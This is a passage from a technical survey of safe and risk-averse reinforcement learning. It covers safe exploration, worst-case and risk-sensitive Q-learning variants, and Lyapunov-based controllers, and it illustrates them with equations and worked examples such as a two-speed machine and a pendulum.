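where $\Box$ means "always", I is the intermediary rover and L the lander. Another property requires the lander eventually to receive something whenever the first rover has delivered. The three plans have two, two and three states, so the checker has at most 12 combinations to consider. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents, which is a problem if an agent has to wait for the result before it can respond.

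Some changes to a plan need no new check. If the lander's transmitter fails and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan, every remaining sequence of actions was already possible under the old plan, so the new plan breaks no rules if the old one broke none. Redirecting an action to a different state is also harmless for an invariance if the plan could already reach that state, because no new action becomes possible. Adding an action can break a rule, so the plan must be checked again. Gordon developed incremental algorithms for such cases that re-examine only the affected parts. In the experiments, one of these algorithms was up to half a billion times faster than standard verification.

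The guarantee holds for every action sequence that the plan allows, which makes it much stronger than a limit on expected cost. But the properties concern only the actions in the model, which assumes that the agents act in step and correctly observe each other's actions. A verified plan can keep a rover from delivering at the wrong moment, but not from driving into a crater that is missing from the automaton.

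### Explorers that assume every mistake is reversible

In the same years, theorists proved how fast a learner could master an unknown MDP by trying unfamiliar actions. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced E3, short for "explicit explore or exploit", in 1998. It treats a state as known once it has tried the actions there often enough. It then either collects reward within the known states or plans a route to an unknown one. Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz soon followed with R-max, which makes the same choice implicitly by assuming that any action it has not tried often enough earns the highest possible reward.

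With high probability, both algorithms come close to the best achievable reward after a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. For long-run averages, the bound also depends on a mixing time, roughly the number of steps a policy takes for its average reward to settle near its long-run value. Some of the steps taken while learning may do damage. To estimate the hot machine's 2 per cent risk with a standard error of one percentage point, a learner needs about 196 fast steps and will break about four machines on average.

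Like the theory behind Altman and Shwartz's adaptive controllers, E3's theory for long-run averages can ignore these breakdowns because it assumes that the system can recover from them. With discounting, E3 does not need this assumption, but it guarantees only that the learner will have a nearly optimal policy from the state in which it ends up. A learner that has broken its only machine still meets this guarantee, because no policy can do better than any other once the machine is broken.

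Moldovan and Abbeel's central objection in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) was that almost all exploration methods treat ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption. An MDP is ergodic, in their definition, if some policy leads from any state to any other. A helicopter that has crashed while learning to fly cannot take off again, so proofs that assume ergodicity do not apply to it. The learner may also explore poorly, because it can get stuck early and learn nothing more.

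### Returnability as a constraint

Moldovan and Abbeel turned the assumption into a requirement. The learner has a home state $s_0$ and a belief, which assigns probabilities to the possible transition models. It explores under a policy $\pi$ until a random recall time, and then switches to a return policy $\rho$. The exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a single $\rho$ for which

$$\Pr\big(\text{the system gets back to } s_0 \text{ after the recall}\big) \ge \delta.$$

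Here $\delta$ is the probability of success, so a safe learner needs $\delta$ close to 1. This probability accounts for both bad luck and uncertainty about the model. The chance of recall at each step is $1-\gamma$.

A list of safe states and actions would be a simpler definition of safety, but it fails because safety also depends on how often the learner uses them. On the two-speed machine, for example, a 5 per cent risk limit allowed two fast steps while hot but not a third. Requiring only that every possible model contain some way home also fails, because it would let the learner descend into a valley with two exits, one leading home and the other over a cliff, even if it had no idea which was which.

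It is also a mistake to plan with the average of the possible models. Suppose a rover must climb a slope to get out, and there is an even chance that either every attempt will succeed or every attempt will fail. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to get out eventually, when in fact it has a 50 per cent chance of being stuck for ever.

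Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. They do plan with the average model, but they charge each action for the uncertainty about its result:

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(0,\; P(s,a,s') - \bar P(s,a,s')\big)\big],$$

where $P$ is the unknown transition probability and $\bar P$ its average under the belief. The charge is zero if the learner already knows the probabilities. For the doubtful slope it is −0.5 per attempt, so persistence no longer looks safe. The computer first finds the best return policy, which is an ordinary MDP problem. It then finds the policy that explores most while keeping the corrected chance of return above $\delta$. This second problem is a constrained MDP, which Moldovan and Abbeel solve by linear programming over occupation measures. The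 solutions tend to randomise, which sometimes led to aimless wandering, so the learner takes the safest of the actions that the solution proposes.

The method was tested on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using real terrain data. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it could not leave. Each run lasted 15,000 steps. The table gives the reduction in the entropy of the height map, a measure of how much the rover learned about the terrain.

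| Required chance of return | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. A rover with a 0.98 requirement based on the uncorrected average model did just as badly. On random grids of up to 40 by 40 squares, safety constraints also increased the share of the map that the learner uncovered. The Mars results cover only one area and give a single entropy figure per setting, so the advantage of 0.70 over 0.90 could be partly luck.

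The guarantee is weaker over a whole mission than the table suggests. The algorithm plans again after every step and takes the current state as the new home, so each plan is allowed its own chance of failure of up to 2 per cent. If 34 successive plans each carried the full 2 per cent risk, the chance of avoiding a trap throughout would be about one half. The guarantee also depends on the prior belief. The learner must be able to judge a slope before driving onto it, so Moldovan and Abbeel let beliefs about different places be correlated.

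Later methods build up a set of states from which the learner can always return. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) assumes that the learner knows exactly which state each action leads to, and uses a statistical model to predict which unvisited states are safe. The learner may enter a new state only if the model classifies it as safe and the learner can reach it from the current safe set and return through safe states alone. Moldovan and Abbeel's objection to listing safe states does not apply here, because repeating an action whose result is certain adds no risk.

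*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) allows actions to have random and unknown results. The learner instead needs analogies, which are information about how similarly actions behave in different places, and an initial safe set within which it can get from any state to any other. It adds actions to this set only if they keep it inside the enlarged set and, from every state there, leave some chance of returning to the initial set. If the enlarged set is finite, the learner is certain to return eventually because it can keep trying. The enlarged set therefore has the ergodicity that earlier exploration methods assumed for the whole MDP.

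## 1994 to 2003: learning rules for the worst case and for aversion to risk

The way a learner updates its estimates can also make it cautious. From 1994, several researchers changed the Q-learning rule so that the estimates reflected the worst possible return, an exponential utility or the variance, instead of the expected return alone. These rules need no teacher, map or table of transition probabilities, but the learner usually has to experience a bad outcome before its estimates can reflect it.

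### Heger's objection to the average

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that the expected value can be "treacherous" for making decisions. García and Fernández reproduce Heger's example, which compares two policies. The first has an expected return of $311+2\gamma$ and a worst possible return of $44+2\gamma$. The second always returns $310+2\gamma$. Under the usual criterion of maximizing expected return, the first policy is better because it returns 1 more on average, although it can return 266 less than the second. Someone might reasonably accept that gamble if they repeat the task thousands of times, but refuse it if they can do the task only once.

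Heger's alternative was the worst-case or minimax criterion, which judges a policy by the worst return that can occur with positive probability. Write $\underline{Q}(s,a)$ for the highest return that a policy can guarantee after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Then

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{s':\,T(s,a,s')>0}\ \max_b\, \underline{Q}(s',b).$$

This is the Bellman equation with a minimum over the possible next states in place of the average. Coraluppi and Marcus point out that all that matters here about a run's probability is whether it is zero. For the two-speed machine at $\gamma=0.9$, running fast while hot guarantees a return of only 2, because the machine may break at once. Running slow and then following the careful policy guarantees 14.7. The worst-case criterion therefore selects the careful policy, and would still do so if the chance of a breakdown were one in a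 billion.

Discounting causes less trouble with the worst-case criterion than with exponential utility. Multiplying all future returns by $\gamma$ does not change which of them is the worst, so a stationary policy, which applies the same rule at every step, is optimal if the controller can observe the state. Coraluppi and Marcus warn that minimax problems generally have no stationary optimal policy, but their warning covers a wider class of problems, including those in which the controller observes the state only partly.

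### Learning from the worst outcome

Heger's learning rule, $\hat Q$-learning (pronounced "Q-hat"), applies the same idea to single observations. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and landing in $s'$, the learner sets

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Big(\hat Q(s,a),\ r+\gamma\max_b \hat Q(s',b)\Big).$$

The rule has no learning rate because it doesn't average anything. Ordinary Q-learning needs many samples to find out how often a hot machine breaks. The minimum depends only on whether the machine can break, so seeing it break again adds no information once the estimates for the next states have settled.

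Since the estimates can only fall, they must start at or above the correct values. No return from the machine can exceed 20 at $\gamma=0.9$, so 20 is a safe starting value. If every estimate started at 0, no target would be lower, and the estimates would stay at 0.

In the convergence proof, as long as every estimate is at or above $\underline{Q}$, every target is too, because each target comes from one possible next state and $\underline{Q}$ already allows for the worst one. The estimates therefore never fall below $\underline{Q}$. If the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, then with probability one it meets every possible transition infinitely often, and the values on which the estimates settle cannot exceed any of the resulting targets. Only $\underline{Q}$ meets both conditions, so the estimates converge to it.

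In the limit, then, the learner's policy has the best possible guaranteed return, but the theorem offers no protection before that. Suppose the designer sets the initial estimates to 0 for the broken machine and 20 for everything else. A learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate will run a hot machine fast, since nothing has yet lowered the estimate for doing so. It will continue until the machine breaks, after 50 hot steps on average. That one breakdown lowers the estimate to 2, and the learner never runs a hot machine fast again. In ordinary Q-learning, the estimate would drop only to about 15.5, and the learner would later go back to running hot machines fast.

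Losing one machine may be acceptable to a factory that owns hundreds, but not to someone who owns only one. The high starting values add to the danger, because each action keeps its high value until it has gone wrong during learning.

Training in a simulator makes the breakdown harmless, but only if it happens there. The chance of seeing no breakdown in 50 fast steps is about 36 per cent, and the learner would then leave the simulator with its estimate for running hot machines fast still at 20. A faulty sensor can cause the opposite error. If it reports a breakdown that never happened, the estimate falls to 2 and no later experience can raise it.

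In 1996, Michael Littman and Csaba Szepesvári proved a general convergence result that covers both $\hat Q$-learning and ordinary Q-learning. They allowed other operations in place of the average over next states and the maximum over actions, provided each is a non-expansion, meaning that its output never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs. Averages, minima and maxima all have this property. Discounting then shrinks any error by a factor of $\gamma$ at each step of lookahead, so there is only one correct set of values for the estimates to approach.

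These theorems assume a table with one entry for each state and action. Most real problems are too large for that, so the learner must approximate the values, for example with a neural network, and may not converge. In *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks*, Heger (1996) analysed how much worse a policy becomes when it relies on approximate values, extending earlier results for expected returns to the worst case. A standard bound of this type limits the loss to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ if no estimate is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, and the same argument works for expected and worst-case returns. With an error of 0.1, the policy could lose up to 2 units of guaranteed return at $\gamma=0.9$, and up to 20 at $\gamma=0.99$.

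### Where the worst case misleads

The worst-case criterion works well for the machine because slow running is safe. Suppose that slow running could also break a hot machine, but only once in a million steps. The worst outcome for a hot machine would then be immediate breakage at either speed, with a return of 2 if it was running fast and 1 if it was running slow. The best choice under the criterion would therefore be to run a hot machine fast, at 20,000 times the risk. For a cool machine, the best choice would be to run slow for ever, with a guaranteed return of 10. When every action might end in disaster, the criterion no longer favours the action that makes disaster less likely.

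In 2003, Chris Gaskett found a similar problem in a stochastic "cliff world", where the learner has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. According to García and Fernández, $\hat Q$-learning was so pessimistic that it did more harm than good, and the learner never reached the goal. A likely reason is that when a step can randomly move the learner in an unintended direction, a fall is the worst case for many routes, so the learner has little reason to choose the one that leads to the goal.

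Gaskett proposed a compromise called $\beta$-pessimistic Q-learning. With the weight written as $w$, since $\beta$ already stands for the attitude to risk, its target is

$$y = r+\gamma\Big((1-w)\max_b Q(s',b) + w\min_b Q(s',b)\Big).$$

At $w=0$ this is ordinary Q-learning. At $w=0.5$, Gaskett's learner was about as pessimistic as with $\hat Q$-learning, but sometimes reached the goal.

García and Fernández describe $w=1$ as the minimax algorithm, but Gaskett's rule takes the minimum over the learner's own next actions, while Heger's criterion takes the worst of the possible next states. Gaskett's rule makes sense at the edge of a cliff, where the danger is a bad next action, but it does not help with the two-speed machine, where the danger is the random result of the present action. There, the rule selects running fast while hot at every weight from 0 to 1.

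Heger had proposed a different remedy in 1994, the $\alpha$-value of the return, which ignores the worst returns as long as their total probability stays below a chosen level. At a level of 5 per cent, always running the machine fast from a cool start has an $\alpha$-value of 6.9, because the machine may break during one of its first three hot steps. The careful policy has an $\alpha$-value of 15.3. Always running fast has the higher value only when the level exceeds about 21.5 per cent. A one-in-a-million defect in slow running hardly matters. However, the $\alpha$-value does not depend on how bad the ignored returns are, so it does not distinguish a rare catastrophe from a rare disappointing return.

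### From exponential utility to the worst case

Exponential utility takes account of both how bad an outcome is and how likely it is, and it approaches the worst-case criterion as aversion to risk grows. Suppose that a run has a fixed length and that its worst return, $m$, occurs with probability $p$. For negative $\beta$,

$$p\,e^{\beta m} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big] \le e^{\beta m}.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\beta$, which reverses the inequalities, gives

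$$m \le U_\beta(R) \le m+\frac{\log(1/p)}{|\beta|}.$$

As $\beta$ approaches $-\infty$, the last term disappears and the certain equivalent $U_\beta(R)$ approaches the worst return. The rarer that return is, the more risk aversion is needed to bring the certain equivalent close to it. To guarantee a gap of at most 1 unit, $\beta$ must be about −4 if the worst return has a probability of 2 per cent, and about −14 if the probability is one in a million. At $\beta=-0.2$, the one-in-a-million defect in slow running has practically no effect.

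Coraluppi and Marcus derived this limit, but they doubted that adjusting $\beta$ was a good way to balance average performance against the worst case. They gave an example with a single choice among three actions:

| Action | Possible costs | Expected cost | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 2, equally likely | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.01 with probability 0.98, otherwise 0.01 or 2.01 | 1.01 | 2.01 |
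| 3 | 1.02 for certain | 1.02 | 1.02 |

A risk-neutral controller chooses action 1, and a worst-case controller chooses action 3. A controller that uses exponential utility with mild risk aversion, at $\beta=-0.1$, chooses action 2, which has a higher mean cost and a higher worst-case cost than action 1. This is a defect only if the designer cares only about the mean and the worst case. Action 2 reduces the chance of a cost of about 2 from 50 per cent to 1 per cent and raises the average cost by 0.01, a trade many people would accept.

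For designers who care about only those two measures, Coraluppi and Marcus proposed minimising the expected cost among all policies whose worst cost stays below a fixed bound. Loosening the bound never makes the average worse, and no other policy is at least as good on both measures and better on one. For example, to guarantee a return of at least 10 from the two-speed machine, the best policy runs it slow the first four times it is hot and fast from then on. Even if the machine breaks down as soon as it switches to fast, the total return is 10.3. The expected return is 16.1. Exponential utility at $\beta=-0.2$ happens to select the same policy, but the designer can't read the guaranteed return from $\beta$. The drawback of the mixed criterion is that the controller has to keep track of past rewards. On an infinite horizon, Coraluppi and Marcus also use a finite approximation that can exceed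 the bound by a small chosen amount.

In artificial intelligence, Koenig and Simmons (1993) used exponential utility in *Utility-Based Planning* to adapt existing planning programs to different attitudes to risk. They considered risk-seeking planners as well as cautious ones. For example, a robot in a competition where only first place counts should take chances if its rivals may be faster.

Their method multiplies each transition probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reward for that step and is always negative in their problems. For a risk-seeking planner, $\beta$ is positive, so the factor is below 1 and the products can serve as transition probabilities in a new problem. The remaining probability is assigned to a transition into a dead end with no reward. A standard planner that maximises the probability of reaching the goal in the new problem also maximises expected utility in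 the original one.

For a risk-averse planner, the factor is above 1 and the products can no longer be probabilities. The equations still work in many cases, but the expected utility of a plan can be minus infinity. Suppose a robot arm has to place one block on another, each attempt takes one minute, and an attempt fails with probability $p$. The expected utility is finite only if $p\,e^{|\beta|}<1$. At $\beta=-0.7$, an arm that fails 60 per cent of the time and one that fails 90 per cent of the time both have an expected utility of minus infinity. The planner therefore ranks them equally, although the first needs 2.5 attempts on average and the second needs 10. Koenig and Simmons describe such a planner as "scared". The pure worst-case criterion cannot rank arms that can fail either, because in the worst run every such arm fails for ever.

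### Giving bad surprises more weight

Koenig and Simmons had a full model of the problem. Ralph Neuneier and Oliver Mihatsch, who worked at Siemens in Munich, wanted a rule that could learn without one and could be set anywhere between the average and the worst case. In *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Neuneier and Mihatsch, 1998), they changed how strongly the learner reacts to surprises. In ordinary Q-learning, the surprise is the temporal difference $y - Q(s,a)$, the gap between the target and the old estimate. Neuneier and Mihatsch transform it before using it:

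$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,\chi_\kappa\big(y-Q(s,a)\big),\qquad \chi_\kappa(x)=\begin{cases}(1-\kappa)\,x & x\ge 0\\ (1+\kappa)\,x & x<0.\end{cases}$$

The parameter $\kappa$ lies between −1 and 1. A positive $\kappa$ gives bad surprises more weight than good ones, a negative $\kappa$ does the reverse, and $\kappa=0$ gives ordinary Q-learning.

In one example, the estimate for running a hot machine fast is 16.95, with $\gamma=0.9$ and a learning rate of 0.1. If the machine survives the step, the target is 17.25 and the surprise is about 0.3. If it breaks, the target is 2 and the surprise is about −14.95. With $\kappa=0.5$, a breakdown changes the estimate by $0.1\times1.5\times(-14.95)=-2.24$. The table shows the new estimate in each case, and its last column gives the chance of a breakdown at which ordinary Q-learning would settle on the same values.

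| $\kappa$ | Estimate after survival | Estimate after a breakdown | Equivalent chance of breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.98 | 15.45 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 16.96 | 14.71 | 5.8% |
| 0.9 | 16.95 | 14.11 | 27.9% |

When an action has just one good and one bad outcome, the rule in effect multiplies the odds of the bad one by $(1+\kappa)/(1-\kappa)$. In the machine example, it learns the careful policy when $\kappa$ exceeds about 0.34. Unlike a choice of $\beta$, this threshold does not depend on the units of the reward.

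Neuneier and Mihatsch state that for every $\kappa$ strictly between −1 and 1, the rule has a unique solution, and a learner with a table of estimates converges to it with probability one under the usual conditions for Q-learning. Convergence slows as $\kappa$ approaches either extreme. They also bound the performance of the resulting policy. As $\kappa$ approaches 0, its expected return approaches the best possible expected return, and as $\kappa$ approaches 1, its worst return approaches the best that any policy can guarantee. Both bounds are tighter when the best expected return is close to the best guaranteed return. The 1998 paper omits the detailed proofs for lack of space.

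It is less clear what a policy optimises when $\kappa$ is intermediate. García and Fernández say the method has the same limiting behaviour as exponential utility, but that describes only the extreme values of $\kappa$. At intermediate values, the rule applies risk aversion at each step, much as Porteus's version of the exponential criterion does. The designer sets neither a limit on losses nor a probability of failure.

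Neuneier and Mihatsch tested the rule on an artificial share whose price moved between 1 and 2. The price tended to rise, but the higher it was, the more likely it was to fall suddenly to a low value. At each step, the investor held either cash or the share, and paid transaction costs to move from cash into the share. The learner trained on 2,000 simulated prices. As $\kappa$ rose from 0 to 0.8, it invested less and less. At 0.9, it invested in only five of the situations in its table. The worst-case policy never invested, because the price could always fall.

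Neuneier and Mihatsch then started 10,000 runs from a price at which a crash was likely, for each of three values of $\kappa$. The policies for $\kappa = 0.2$ and $\kappa = 0.4$ had fewer losses than the risk-neutral policy, and the gains did not differ significantly. This is an advantage over a penalty on variance, which discourages unusually large gains as well as losses. But they had designed the market so that crashes were most likely at high prices, which made crashes fairly easy to avoid.

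The task was also unusually safe to learn, because an investor too small to move the market can replay historical prices and learn about crashes without losing any money. Someone learning to run a hot machine fast has a similar record of failures only if other people have already broken machines.

García and Fernández object more generally to methods that build caution into the action values. They argue that these values no longer reflect an action's true long-term worth, and that updating them conservatively may make the learner too pessimistic.

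Shen and colleagues (2014) later generalised the idea in *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning* by applying a utility function of the designer's choice to the temporal difference. This effectively transforms both the rewards and the transition probabilities. With suitable functions, the learner reproduces features of human choice, such as different attitudes to gains and losses, that are described by prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk.

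### Learning exponential utility and variance

Neuneier and Mihatsch avoided exponential utility because the best policy under it may change with time, even in discounted problems that never end, and because they believed that no model-free learning rule could exist for it. A few years later, Borkar published such a rule for finite systems in *Q-learning for risk-sensitive control* (2002) and proved that it converges to the desired solution with probability one. García and Fernández trace this line of work to 2001.

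Discounting explains most of the disagreement. It shrinks $\beta$ at every step, so the learner would need estimates for a whole series of attitudes to risk. For the certain equivalent gained per step over an endless run, which Howard and Matheson had studied in 1972, $\beta$ stays constant. The Bellman equation then multiplies the value of the next state by $e^{\beta r}$, and the learner can estimate the average of these products from samples, as in ordinary Q-learning. A rule of this kind for negative $\beta$ is

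$$W(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,W(s,a)+\alpha\,\frac{e^{\beta r}\min_b W(s',b)}{W(s_0,a_0)},$$

where $(s_0,a_0)$ is a fixed state-action pair. Dividing by its value stops the products from growing or shrinking without limit. When the estimates converge, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log W(s_0,a_0)$ is the certain equivalent per step.

The guarantee is for the long run, and strong risk aversion can make learning slow. At $\beta=-1$, a single loss of 15 multiplies the sample by about 3.3 million. If such losses are rare, the estimates do not reflect them for a long time and then jump when one occurs. Basu and colleagues extended Borkar's approach to continuous states in 2008.

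In 2002, Sato and colleagues used the variance directly, with an objective that combines the mean and variance of the return. Sobel's formula for the variance shows how a learner can estimate it without a model. Write $\delta$ for the temporal difference under the current policy. The variance then satisfies

$$\mathrm{Var}(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta^2+\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(s')\big],$$

so a second table can store variances and use $\delta^2+\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(s')$ as its target after each step. For a hot machine that always runs fast, $\delta^2$ is about 0.09 when the machine survives and 223 when it breaks. Its average is 4.56, of which breakdowns contribute 98 per cent. If the expected returns are already right, a learner that has not yet seen a breakdown will therefore put the variance at less than a twentieth of its true value.

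García and Fernández object that the method of Sato and colleagues assumes that returns are normally distributed, which they rarely are. The machine's returns, for example, are not, because they can't exceed 20 but have a long tail of low values from early breakdowns. Choosing the best policy also remains NP-hard even with an estimate of the variance, so a learner that improves its policy gradually may stop at a local optimum.

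### Risk-averse learning in 2025 and 2026

More recent methods have stronger theory, and many still use the exponential criterion. *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a Q-learning algorithm for the undiscounted total reward, with guarantees on convergence and performance. Without discounting, the attitude to risk doesn't fade over time, so the algorithm can look for the best stationary policy. The algorithm works with the certain equivalent $U_\beta$, which the paper calls the entropic risk measure, and with the related entropic value-at-risk.

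The second measure removes the need to choose $\beta$. The designer instead names a probability $q$, and the measure is the highest value over all negative $\beta$ of

$$U_\beta(R)-\frac{\log(1/q)}{|\beta|}.$$

The chance that the return falls below this value is at most $q$. An operator may find it much easier to say that one run in twenty may fall below the stated return than to choose a coefficient for an exponential. In the experiments in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithm converged quickly and reliably on problems small enough for a table of values.

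For larger problems, Kose and Ruszczynski (2020), in *Risk-Averse Learning by Temporal Difference Methods*, combined risk aversion with approximate values. They proved that their methods converge with probability one and tested them on a complex transportation problem. Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, used exponential criteria in actor-critic learning. According to their analysis, these criteria reduce the experience needed and make the policy less sensitive to changes in the model. On sensitivity to the model, García and Fernández cite two proofs from 2012 that maximising exponential utility is equivalent to maximising the worst case over a set of possible models.

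Guarantees for the learning period can still be very loose. Ruszczynski and Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning With Markov Risk Measures And Multipattern Risk Approximation*, prove a high-probability regret bound for a risk-averse form of Q-learning. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, the bound is of order $H^2N^H\sqrt{K}$, where $N$ is the size of the small batches of samples that define their measure of risk. The bound therefore grows exponentially with the length of an episode. With ten steps per episode and batches of two, and ignoring constants, it would take about ten billion episodes before the bound guaranteed an average regret per episode below 1.

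## 2000 to 2002: Lyapunov functions and controllers that are safe during learning

An agent using a risk-averse learning rule usually has to experience a failure before it can avoid it. Around 2000, Theodore Perkins and Andrew Barto at the University of Massachusetts instead chose a set of controllers before learning began, such that any sequence of choices among them would bring the system to its goal. They proved this with a Lyapunov function, a function of the state whose continual decrease along the system's path shows that the system reaches or stays in a region. Aleksandr Lyapunov developed the idea in the late nineteenth century to study differential equations.

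For a ball rolling on a flat surface, kinetic energy is a Lyapunov function. Friction removes energy, so an engineer can conclude that the ball will stop without calculating where or when. If the system has a motor or some other input, engineers look for a control Lyapunov function, which some available input can always lower. Often several inputs would lower it, and the engineer can choose among them to pursue a second aim, such as low cost. Perkins and Barto, who trace this idea to a 1960 survey by Kalman and Bertram, let a learner make the choice.

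### The energy of a pendulum

Their main test problem was a pendulum that a weak motor must swing up and balance. Let $\theta$ be its angle from upright and $\dot\theta$ its angular velocity. With length, mass and gravity all equal to 1, it obeys

$$\ddot\theta = \sin\theta + u,$$

where $u$ is the motor's torque, at most 0.225 in either direction. Gravity exerts a torque of 1 on a horizontal pendulum, so the motor can hold the pendulum only about 13 degrees away from hanging straight down. To get it upright, the controller has to swing it back and forth and build up energy.

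The pendulum's mechanical energy is

$$E = 1+\cos\theta+\tfrac12\dot\theta^2,$$

which is 0 when it hangs at rest and 2 when it balances upright. Differentiating and substituting the equation of motion gives

$$\dot E = -\dot\theta\sin\theta+\dot\theta\,\ddot\theta = \dot\theta\,u.$$

The gravity terms cancel, so energy rises when the motor pushes in the direction of motion, falls when it pushes the other way, and stays constant when the motor is off. If the energy is exactly 2 and the motor is off, the pendulum slows as it rises towards the upright position and never swings past it. The controller therefore only has to bring the energy to 2, and the missing energy, $L = 2-E$, can serve as the Lyapunov function.

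Applying full torque in the direction of motion can stall a pendulum at an angle where the motor's torque balances gravity. A pendulum that is barely moving there also barely accelerates, so it gains almost no energy. Perkins and Barto avoid this with controllers that halve the torque near such angles. They prove that one second under such a controller adds at least a fixed amount of energy, whatever the starting state. The gain is at least the smallest torque used times the distance covered, and the pendulum cannot stay nearly still for the whole second because its acceleration never comes close to zero.

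### From random takeovers to a safe set of controllers

In *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2000), Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto wanted a pendulum to reach its target even if the learning failed completely. A pendulum's states are continuous, so Q-learning has to approximate the values and can diverge. Sascha Engelbrecht had started this line of research as a postdoctoral researcher.

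The strictest design in the report lets the learner choose only controllers that lower $L$ by a fixed amount at every step. A looser design requires only that the learner never raise $L$, and a known safe controller takes over at randomly chosen steps. The loosest keeps these takeovers but does not restrict the learner at other steps.

All of these designs reach the target with probability one, but their worst-case waiting times differ greatly. Suppose the safe controller needs ten steps to reach the target and takes over in 1 per cent of steps. If the learner can never raise $L$, ten takeovers in total are enough, which take 1,000 steps on average. If the learner can undo the progress, the proof relies on ten takeovers in a row, which take about $10^{20}$ steps on average.

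In simulation, the loosest design was much slower than the others early in learning but fastest in the final tests. At its best, it beat the safe controller by about 6 per cent. Perkins and colleagues acknowledged that their constraints sometimes limit final performance. They suggested making the takeovers less frequent over time, so that every trial would keep its guarantee while the constraint disappeared in the limit.

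*Heuristic Search in Infinite State Spaces Guided by Lyapunov Analysis* (Perkins and Barto, 2001) applies the same method to search programs. With infinitely many states, a search may run forever even though a solution exists. A Lyapunov analysis can prove that a path to the goal exists and guarantee that the search finds it.

The 2002 paper develops the strictest design and extends it to general MDPs, including those with random transitions. It treats the learner as a black box, so the guarantees hold whether the learner is improving, choosing at random or following an old policy. Singh and colleagues had done something similar for robot navigation by blending two controllers. But Perkins and Barto point out that blending the directions of two Lyapunov functions does not generally preserve the properties of either.

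### Two theorems

Let $T$ be a set of target states, $L$ a function that is positive everywhere outside $T$, and $\Delta$ a fixed positive number.

**Theorem 1.** Suppose that from every state $s$ outside $T$, every allowed action leads either into $T$ or to a state $s'$ with $L(s') \le L(s)-\Delta$. Then from any $s$ outside $T$, the system enters $T$ within $\lceil L(s)/\Delta\rceil$ steps, where the brackets mean rounding up.

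To prove this, suppose the system takes $k=\lceil L(s)/\Delta\rceil$ steps without entering $T$. Each step lowers $L$ by at least $\Delta$, so after $k$ steps $L$ is at most $L(s)-k\Delta$, which is zero or less. But $L$ is positive outside $T$, so the system must enter $T$ within $k$ steps.

For example, suppose a machine is 47 degrees too hot and the learner can choose between two fans, each of which cools it by at least 5 degrees per minute. Whichever fan the learner chooses each minute, the machine is cool enough within ten minutes.

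Random disturbances often make it impossible to guarantee descent at every step. The second theorem requires only a chance of descent.

**Theorem 2.** Suppose that $L$ is at most some number $U$ outside $T$, and that at every step outside $T$, regardless of what happened before, the learner has probability at least $q$ of choosing an action that, with probability at least $p$, leads into $T$ or lowers $L$ by at least $\Delta$. Then the system enters $T$ with probability one, and the probability that it has not done so within $k$ steps is below a bound that decays exponentially in $k$.

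Call a step good if it enters $T$ or lowers $L$ by at least $\Delta$. By the argument for Theorem 1, $n=\lceil U/\Delta\rceil$ good steps in a row always reach $T$. The probability that $n$ successive steps are all good is at least $(pq)^n$. Now divide the run into blocks of $n$ steps. The probability that none of the first $m$ blocks consists entirely of good steps is at most

$$\big(1-(pq)^n\big)^m,$$

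which approaches zero as $m$ grows. The bound $U$ is necessary because the system might otherwise drift so far from the target that no fixed number of good steps could bring it back. If $n$ is 10 and each step is good with probability 0.9, the chance of missing the target for 100 steps is at most 1.4 per cent.

### What the theorems guarantee

Perkins and Barto list five properties that a designer might want: remaining in $T$ after starting there, reaching $T$, reaching $T$ and remaining there, spending infinitely many steps in $T$, and converging to $T$, meaning that the system's distance from $T$ shrinks to zero. No algorithm can decide, for every system with infinitely many states, whether these properties hold, so the designer needs specific knowledge of the system, such as a Lyapunov function.

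Theorem 1 guarantees that the system always reaches $T$, while Theorem 2 guarantees that it does so with probability one. Theorem 1 also keeps $L$ at or below its initial value until the system arrives, so the system stays in the set of states where $L(s)\le L(s_0)$. If that set contains no dangerous states, the learner is safe all the way to the target. Theorem 2 doesn't give this protection because $L$ may rise between good steps.

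The theorems do not cover what happens inside $T$. If their conditions still apply whenever the system leaves, it always returns, so it spends infinitely many steps in $T$. Proving that it stays there or converges takes a further argument, which is simple for the pendulum. Once the energy reaches 2 and the motor switches off, the pendulum approaches the upright position and never leaves its neighbourhood.

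### Safe and unsafe learners on the pendulum

The experiments compared four learners that differed in how much they used the energy analysis. The most restricted could choose only between a strong and a gentle controller, both of which always raise the energy. The second could also apply full constant torque in either direction, and the third could apply only the constant torques. For these three learners, the motor switched off once the energy reached 2. The fourth and least informed learner had no such rule, and it could use the constant torques or a linear controller that can balance the pendulum only when it is close to upright.

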